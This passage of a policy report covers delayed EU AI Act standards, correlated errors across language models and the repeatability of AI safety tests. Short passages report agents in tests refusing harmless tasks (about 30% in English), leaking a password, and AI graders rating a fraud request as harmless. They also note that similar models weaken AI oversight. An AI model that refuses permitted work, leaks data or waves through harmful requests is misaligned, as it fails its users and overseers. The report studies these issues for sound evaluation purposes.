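At a plenary in Copenhagen, the committee then presented a new calendar with strict time limits on resolving comments, as reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The cybersecurity draft entered the enquiry in May 2026, nine months after its target of August 2025. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of January 2027, so at least part of the set will miss the 2026 target too.

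### New dates for the law

The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The regulation cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

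The Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this and fixed the dates. The Commission's plan would have spared companies from duties that nobody yet knew how to check. But it would also have given companies a reason to delay the standards, since many of the experts on a standards committee work for companies that will have to follow the result.

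Because the dates are fixed, the duties start in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. Without standards, a company that sells hiring software would have to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate, document its reasons and hope that the authorities agree, because it would have no presumption of conformity to rely on. It would probably assess its own compliance, since biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor. Two companies with similar products could reach different conclusions about what is appropriate, and so could the authorities of two countries.

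Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. From August 2028, under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI will keep that option only if it has also applied standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. If only the robustness standard were missing, the manufacturer would still have to go to an outside assessor, who would have no robustness standard to use either.

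The Act lets the Commission fill the gap itself by adopting "common specifications", technical requirements that can stand in for missing standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was more open to issuing guidance, which would help companies but would not give them the presumption of conformity. The new regulation requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time", but sets no penalty if it doesn't.

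A provider that has put a type and model of AI system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling new units without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. PRC-029-1 makes a similar but narrower allowance for old solar plants.

### A process standard comes first

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was ready first. It sets out how AI providers should define, run, maintain and improve a quality management system, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. In July 2026, Luxembourg's list already included it among the published standards. European Parliament Research dates its publication as a harmonised standard to October 2026, which is probably the date of its citation in the Official Journal. The other nine areas were still in development at that point.

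Coglianese and Lazer's account of process rules would predict this order. It is easier to agree on how a company should keep records and assign responsibility than on how many errors its product may make, especially when one standard has to cover both hiring software and scan-reading software. But the order doesn't show that the committee preferred process, because the Act itself requires a quality management system and somebody had to write a process standard for it.

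The result fits awkwardly with the Commission's own criteria for a good harmonised standard, which suit a product such as a lift much better than a quality management system. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should contain tests that different people can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Its requirements should cover the design and properties of the product rather than the competence or resources of the company.

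An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission judged it unsuitable because it uses "risk" in a different sense and has a different overall aim. The risk management draft, by contrast, covers risks that an AI system poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is not meant for managing risks to the organisation.

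### What the risk management draft leaves to the provider

The enquiry draft of prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is about 70 pages long, including about 15 pages of definitions. It treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and sets out a series of steps for the provider.

Management first writes a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the provider uses it to set criteria. Some criteria apply to each residual risk, meaning the risk left after precautions, and others apply to the overall residual risk. The provider then describes what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, identifies the hazards, estimates the risks and compares them with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the provider adds controls in a set order of preference, checks that they work and evaluates the remaining risk. It also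 plans and reports its tests, some of which may be run in real-world conditions. After the system goes on sale, the provider keeps collecting information and acts on it.

This process is thorough and would make a careless company think about things it might otherwise miss. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and requires each provider to set its own objective criteria.

Suppose the company behind the scan reader decides to accept missing 2 bleeds in every 100 and cites published miss rates for radiologists as evidence. A competitor settles on 4 in 100, arguing that its customers are small hospitals with no radiologist on duty at night. If both have followed the steps and documented their reasons, both could comply. The draft has an annex on what counts as objective evidence for such criteria, which should rule out invented numbers but would not require the two companies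 to accept the same miss rate.

The draft's wording on risk levels closely follows ISO 14971, the established standard on risk management for medical devices, which also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. This works tolerably well for devices because other standards set many of the numerical limits. For example, the maker of a heart monitor can look up how much electric current may leak from it. For an AI system, the standards on accuracy and robustness are the natural place to look for such limits, or at least for the tests those limits would depend on.

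The draft would help with one part of the hospital problem. The provider supplies all 200 hospitals, so a duty to collect and review information after sale could help it spot a pattern of misses that no single hospital could see. This depends on the hospitals discovering the misses and reporting them.

### Accuracy and robustness start again

National standards bodies' catalogues conflict on what has happened to the work on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 originally planned prEN 18229, its "trustworthiness framework", in two parts, with Part 1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covering accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, still describes Part 2 this way and lists a comment period that closed in January 2026.

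By July, Luxembourg's list had three parts, for logging, transparency and human oversight, and none for accuracy or robustness. Both subjects have since returned. In separate entries, the German standards body DIN lists accuracy as a new Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as Part 5, both begun on 4 August 2026. Neither entry lists a draft.

The confusion comes mostly from a third German entry, where DIN still calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" but the abstract is about transparency. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, lists the same abstract in its *AI trustworthiness framework* under the title "Transparency", so the German title is almost certainly out of date. The framework now has five parts. JTC 21 has drafts of the parts on logging and transparency, but has restarted work on accuracy and robustness as separate projects.

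The split probably lets the easier parts go ahead before the harder ones, but it leaves very little time for the standards on accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 took about 25 months from project adoption to its apparent citation. At the same pace, standards begun in August 2026 would be ready in about September 2028, nine months after the duties start for Annex III uses and a month after they start for products. Reusing material from the old Part 2 should save the committee time, but the subject is also harder.

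The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is in a better position. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18228 could be cited around May 2027, which would give providers about half a year to adapt before the December deadline.

### Why the standards are late

EN 18286 offers a rough way to separate the causes of the delay. The standard needs no method for testing an AI model, so immature science can hardly have delayed it much, but it was published more than a year after the original deadline. The committee took about 22 months from adopting the project to publication. If it had started when the request arrived in May 2023 and worked at the same speed, it would have finished around March 2025, just before the deadline. This estimate is generous, since the October shortcuts may have sped up the last stage, and in 2023 the committee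 would have been working from an unfinished law. Still, it suggests that the timetable and the late start explain most of the first year or so of delay.

The committee's working methods also explain some of the delay. The February 2025 review found that the standards did not fit together well, and the committee was still rearranging them in 2026. The May draft on risk management refers to the old Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, which JTC 21 had split into three by July. The logging draft came out later than the risk management draft, even though deciding what a system should log poses little scientific difficulty.

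The Commission also had less leverage than FERC, because it had no equivalent of NERC's Section 321 for forcing a new draft and a ballot. It could only wait, refuse to cite a poor standard, or write its own specifications, which it had said it was not planning to do.

Covering fundamental rights slowed some standards much more than others. It helps explain why the committee wrote its own text on risk management instead of sharing the work with ISO and IEC, and it makes that text harder to write. Doctors can estimate the probability and severity of a missed bleed, but unfair treatment and loss of privacy have no comparable unit. An annex to the draft deals separately with how providers should set criteria for interference with rights, and with how the protection of rights varies. The cybersecurity draft had little to do with fundamental rights, but it still reached its enquiry more than eight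 months late.

The committee's size and resources are harder to quantify. CEN and CENELEC say JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. A committee that works by consensus slows down as more people have to agree, and the boards evidently thought so too, since their remedy was a small drafting group. A large committee can still lack the right experts, and in a public notice, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, StandICT.eu appealed for specialists in those two subjects. The programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts across all information technology standards, or roughly €8,000 each, which does not buy much of a specialist's time. Shortages of experts probably slowed all of the committee's work, especially on accuracy and robustness.

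Secrecy can explain little of the delay, although it is a frequent complaint about the process. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. The Commission replied that it held no official figures, but cited a survey on the committee's platform in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That headcount doesn't measure influence, and the committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing each other's affiliations without consent.

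The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still pressed the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published two days later. Closed working papers don't slow drafting and may even speed it up, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a disagreement is scientific or commercial, and so to judge how much of the delay was unavoidable. The Commission has also proposed a new law on European standardisation with stricter transparency rules, described in Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for most of these standards.

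Immature science matters most as an explanation for the missing standards on accuracy and robustness. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a repeatable test is hard to write for AI systems because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and a small change in the test data can cause a large drop in performance. They have some inside knowledge, as StandICT.eu lists Bisconti as a chair in the work on the transparency part.

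They think standards can cope with the varying outputs. A standard could require a measured property, such as the miss rate, to stay within a stated range when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, instead of requiring identical results. This seems workable for a system that reads scans. It is much harder for one that holds open-ended conversations or uses other software, because the harmful behaviour may depend on a combination of conditions that nobody thought to test.

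Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set limits that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the tests and separate standards for each sector to set the passing thresholds. If they are right, the hospitals' supplier may still not know how many missed bleeds are acceptable, even if prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 are published on time.

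The Digital Omnibus creates an opening for sector standards by obliging the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and existing product laws. These are supposed to build on the harmonised AI standards, most of which do not exist yet. A standard for medical AI would be the obvious place to set a limit on missed bleeds, but under this plan the people writing it would have to wait for the general standards on accuracy and robustness.

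## Defining a failure that many AI systems share

The European committee still has to say how accurate and robust a single AI system should be. A resilience standard would also have to deal with failures that hit many systems at once. If one hospital's AI scan reader fails, a neighbouring hospital with a working one can help, but not if both fail together. Engineers call failures correlated when they coincide more often than independent failures would.

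### Four candidates

People who worry about shared AI failures have different events in mind. The simplest is a provider outage, which cuts off all its customers. A provider can also release an update that makes its model worse, as in the example of the 200 hospitals that start missing small bleeds overnight. Both are dangerous because many customers depend on one provider.

Buying from different suppliers may not prevent the other two. Models from competing companies can give the same wrong answer, perhaps because the companies trained them on similar data. Many models can also share a weakness that does no harm until someone exploits it. For example, models that write code sometimes invent software package names, and an attacker can publish malicious code under one of those names and wait for people to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models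 from four companies for this weakness.

A shared weakness is the hardest of these to include in a definition of failure, because nothing has failed yet. A standard could require providers to test for known weaknesses, but the list would always be incomplete. Most research on shared AI failure has measured wrong answers instead.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It uses two public collections of answers. Stanford's HELM collection covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the collection from the AI company Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 questions.

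On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

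Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of that difference is reasonable, since all the employers were filling the same job and some applicants were poorly suited to it. Still, the simulation shows that applying to 20 employers can give an applicant fewer than 20 independent chances when the employers' models rank applicants similarly.

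This way of counting leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses every question. They called it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement between two models and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two equally accurate independent models. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance.

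For a set of questions $D$, where question $x$ has the options $O(x)$ and model 1 gives option $o$ the probability $p_1(o)$,

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ is the average probability that model 1 gives to the right answer. The last term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means that the models agree as much as independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

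Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity works for multiple-choice questions, and they left free text to future work, although most people use these models that way.

Newer models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

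$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

which comes to about 1.4 for these three. Adding more varied models raised this number but did not always improve the verdict. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was worth 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three. A standard that rewarded independence alone could therefore make a service less accurate.

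Models' errors may also be more correlated in unfamiliar situations. When *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts, the average correlation between their errors was 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended and 0.62 for later events. A test built from familiar cases could therefore make a group of models look more independent than they would be in a crisis.

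### Two pairs of scan readers

Suppose two scan readers each misdiagnose 10% of scans. Both are wrong on 1% of scans (10% of 10%) if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they always fail on the same scans.

In two hypothetical pairs of such systems, each system is still wrong on 10% of scans. In pair A, both systems are wrong on the same 2% of scans, and they name the same wrong diagnosis in 90% of those. In pair B, both are wrong on the same 5% of scans, but they name the same wrong diagnosis in only 20% of those. Pair B has more joint failures, but pair A has more identical errors, at 1.8% of all scans compared with 1.0%.

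The published measures also give different results for these pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models using another measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. The table applies each measure to the two pairs, assuming that every scan has six possible diagnoses and each system names one.

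| Measure | Pair A | Pair B | Worse pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2% | 5% | B |
| Both wrong with the same diagnosis | 1.8% | 1.0% | A |
| Same diagnosis when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 90% | 20% | A |
| Same wrong diagnosis when at least one is wrong (Tieman and Markou, before their correction for chance) | 10% | 7% | A |
| Correlation between errors (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.44 | B |
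| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.26 | B |

CAPA may not favour pair B, even though it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, because it also counts agreement on right answers. The systems in pair B are both right on 85% of scans, compared with 82% for pair A.

A standard that capped identical errors at 1.5% of scans would pass B and fail A, while one that capped joint failures at 3% would do the reverse. The better choice depends on what the second system is for. If a hospital runs both systems on every scan and sends disagreements to a radiologist, identical errors are the main danger because nobody gets a warning. If the second system is a backup for when the first one fails, joint failures matter more, since the patient gets a wrong diagnosis from either. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a bleed, both limits count the same errors because there is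 only one way to be wrong.

In real data too, models can fail jointly without making identical errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer, while on others the models' choices were about as scattered as random guesses.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Even after choosing a measure, a committee would need to decide how much shared error is normal. Some scans are simply harder than others. Suppose a tenth of scans are hard and each system gets 55% of those wrong, but only 5% of the rest. Each system is still wrong on 10% of scans overall. If the two have nothing in common except that they find the same scans hard, both will be wrong on

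$$0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 \approx 3.3\%$$

of scans, more than three times the 1% in the simple calculation. By that standard, pair A's 2% is better than expected.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this kind of correction to data from HELM and Hugging Face. Much of the excess agreement disappeared after they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and in some cases it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, so he was partly checking his own earlier result.

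The correction can also hide a real problem, because a statistician usually has to infer which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the correction attributes the shared error to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they saw little correlation until they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent. They concluded that some shared error in the Hugging Face data was real, since the models fell into groups that seemed to match who had built them, but they could not tell whether the same was true on HELM.

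This dispute matters less for a hospital than for a researcher. When both systems miss a patient's bleed, the harm is the same whether or not the scan was hard to read. The hospital can therefore measure its exposure by how often both systems fail on the same scan, without a baseline. The baseline matters when someone has to choose a remedy, because buying a second system that differs more from the first won't help much with scans that are hard for every system.

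Results also vary widely with the task. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported an error correlation of 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Across 62 other tasks, and with a different measure of error, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reported 0.12. A standard could not use either number for head scans. Test format can also affect results. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models and traced the largest pattern in their errors, beyond overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small model.

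A shared failure is easier to define when everyone agrees on the right output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program to see whether the programs would fail independently, and found that they didn't. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

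Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit. In tests of 12 models on 224 programming problems, a vote of five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Correlated errors weaken a backup without making it useless, so a standard would need to specify how much weakening is acceptable. The researchers in both experiments could measure this because they knew the correct output for every test, but hospitals have no reference program that gives the correct reading of every head scan.

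### Why N-1 does not carry over directly

The grid's N-1 criterion, that a network must survive the loss of any one element, assumes that the other elements keep working. Two scan readers built on the same model break that assumption because they can fail together. For outages, a planner could fix this by counting the model as the element, just as two power lines on one tower can count as a single loss. The planner would then switch off the model and see which hospitals still have a service. The test should also check whether the remaining providers can cope, because 200 hospitals moving to them on the same morning could overload them, much as a lost line overloads its neighbours.

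Switching to a backup when a system stops working doesn't help with wrong answers. A broken power line stops carrying current, but a faulty model keeps producing diagnoses, so the hospital may not know that it needs the backup. The backup may also make the same mistake. Tieman and Markou say a backup needs response diversity, a term from ecology meaning that parts that do the same job react differently to the same disturbance.

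Counting suppliers is a poor substitute for measuring shared errors. On one set of tests, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three models from Google. Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors by compressing pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, since two texts with common patterns can be compressed into less space. Models whose answers had less in common also tended to share fewer errors on ten other tests, but the correlation was only about −0.22. The method can therefore help in choosing a backup, but it is far too weak to use as a pass-or-fail test.

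Greater variety also has a drawback. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* contrasts the worry about identical decisions with the opposite worry, that equally accurate models will treat the same person differently. A rule that pushed hospitals towards different systems would make a patient's diagnosis depend more on which hospital they were taken to.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether failures are linked. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide on 11 or 12 November, depending on the report. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments on 16 November, and on 17 November Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA)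 all had problems. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies maintained there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack.

The published explanations differ. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a fix from July, a surge in traffic, and an earlier, unrelated loss of almost 14% of its capacity. In its early findings, the FAA blamed two sites that had flooded its network with data, including one where a contractor was installing a router. Apple blamed an internal update.

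Whether AI caused any of this depends on whether indirect causes count. Microsoft denied that AI was responsible for its outage. The NSA case is less clear. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and organisations had hurried to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had kept the NSA's system from coming back up as expected. No AI system failed at the NSA, but on his account the outage might not have happened if AI had not helped to find the flaws. A standard that covered "failures caused by AI" would need a rule for cases like this.

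The question of whether the outages were linked is similarly ambiguous, because they could be separate and still share a cause, such as pressure to patch old systems quickly. Clayton called them separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes, which is compatible with a shared cause. The patching that followed October's PHP alert can't explain a defect that Microsoft introduced in July, though Microsoft hasn't said what its July fix was for. Several unrelated outages could also have fallen in the same week by chance. To judge that, we would need to know how often outages of this size normally happen, which is the same baseline problem that Jo and colleagues found with wrong answers.

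Each organisation has explained only its own failure, and no federal agency has published an account that examines the outages together. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained anything. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which used to investigate major incidents, has had no members since January 2025. It might not have investigated these outages even with members, since none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage. Two bills in Congress would create a new investigative board covering both cybersecurity and AI, but they lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first.

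### Outages can already be counted

A regulator who wants hospitals to keep working through an outage only needs to count the minutes without service, not to know why the outage happened or whether it was connected to another. A 2016 US presidential directive defines a significant cyber incident by the harm involved and doesn't require an attacker. Financial regulators in the United Kingdom similarly limit disruption whatever its cause.

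People can agree on the causes too, at least when they have the records. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents at large AI services into four groups: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. The raters' agreement was about 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were classifying incidents already marked as severe, so the score doesn't show that they would agree on when a slow service counts as failed. A committee could settle that by setting a time limit, such as counting a service as failed if it doesn't answer within two minutes.

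A bad update falls in between. All 200 hospitals get the same model, so nobody needs to measure whether their errors are correlated. The provider could run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and hold back the release if the new one missed more bleeds. The committee would still have to agree on which scans to use and how large a drop in detection to allow. The comparison would also catch only the mistakes that those scans reveal.

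## Tests of AI safety as candidates for a standard test method

Choosing those scans is one part of writing a test method. AI researchers have already built hundreds of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A standard could in principle name one of them and add a pass mark.

Engineers expect a standard test to measure what it claims to measure, repeat across laboratories, stay valid over time, and predict performance in use. The test for a protection relay, which opens a circuit breaker when the current through a power line gets too high, does all four. A technician feeds the relay a known current and times how long it takes to trip, which is what the grid operator needs to know. A technician in another laboratory will get nearly the same figure, the test will mean the same thing in ten years, and a relay that trips on the bench will almost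 certainly trip on the line. A test of an AI system would have to meet the same requirements, including staying valid as models change.

### What the scores measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well benchmarks for language models do on the first of these. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mentioned benchmarks and language models, then screened the results, partly with an AI model. This left 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A group of 29 experts reviewed these papers for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

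About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two fifths of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Such methods matter for a pass mark. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way from the choice of questions alone, so nobody could say with confidence that the model had cleared a pass mark of 80%.

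These percentages are rough, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stopped at 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It covered every kind of ability, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. Bean and colleagues noted that alignment benchmarks often target contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so safety tests probably have weaker definitions than the average benchmark.

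If safety is loosely defined, a safety score can partly measure something else. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Some tasks were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password. An agent passed if it did the job safely or asked for clarification. It failed if it leaked the password, but it could also fail for refusing the job or being unable to use the tools. Such failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at about 30% in English, so the "safety" score partly measured competence. A hospital may well want both qualities, but a regulator couldn't tell from the score which one was missing.

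In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) propose a sensible remedy for vague definitions, which is to split each broad requirement into statements that an assessor can mark yes, no or "cannot be determined". One of their examples is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. The requirement that it "must not increase transmission risk" is too broad to test, but an assessor can check a narrower statement, such as that the chatbot must ask about a patient's vaccination status if it doesn't know it. Experts then weight each statement by how much harm a failure would do. Two experts could still choose different statements and weights, but their disagreement would be about something specific.

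### The same model in different laboratories

The best evidence on repeatability comes from a group of government AI institutes that test models together. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results of a pilot exercise in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. These included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about passages of text, including some that the passages don't answer. SQuAD2.0's F1 score combines how many answers were right with how many the model missed.

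| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths result had nearly three times the error rate of the American one. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they let the model write. With a pass mark of 95%, the model would at first have failed in two of the three laboratories. After the correction, it would still have failed in London by 0.2 points.

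The SQuAD2.0 gap arose instead because the teams deliberately varied their instructions to the model to see how much difference this made. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones.

A standard could prescribe the exact instructions, but they might suit one company's model better than another's. The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), bases the choice on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers should look for the instructions that bring out its best performance. The choice is easier for a hospital service, because the test can use the same instructions the hospital will use.

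A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, by Seah and colleagues, tested agents. In one half, testers gave two models hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks and varied the instructions, the tools and the randomness of the models' output.

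Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no statistically significant effect on success. This is more encouraging than the pilot, but agents that lost a tool often ran the same commands through another one. One model's success rate on the easier benchmark also fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the instructions asked for explicit reasoning, a drop that could make a model near the pass mark fail. More randomness reduced one model's success but not the other's, so testing both at the same randomness setting would not treat them equally. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. The model that solved 67.5% of the easier puzzles solved only 10.5% of the harder ones, although both sets are supposed to measure hacking skill.

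Repeating a test could also change its result. One of the models solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some of its ten attempts and failed them on others. How the tester counts attempts then matters enormously. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

The same agent can score 30% or 97% on such puzzles, depending on the scoring rule. The higher figure is better for judging the risk from hackers, who can keep trying, and the lower one for judging use in a hospital, which usually needs the right answer the first time.

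Some failures came from the test itself. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the test computer could not reach a file on the internet, and both models failed every attempt. A broken test can make a dangerous system look harmless, so AI testers would need a check equivalent to the calibration laboratories perform on the equipment they use to test relays.

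The other half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information in English and eight other languages. The testers compared the verdicts of human graders with those of two AI models. One AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, so many of the disagreements would not cancel out in a total score.

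Human graders are not fully reliable either. They sometimes disagreed about the same record of an agent's actions, or about the task itself, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More careful grading cannot settle disagreements about the task, because they are about what counts as failure.

### Pass marks and faster models

A threshold also has to remain useful for models released after it was set. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

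If a law passed in early 2025 had required special controls for any model that scored above 50%, that limit would have looked distant. Less than two years later, a model on general release scored well above it. The regulator would then have needed other evidence to tell whether such models had become dangerous or 50% had never been a good sign of danger. The law would also have had to say whether models could use tools, a question few of its drafters would have thought to ask.

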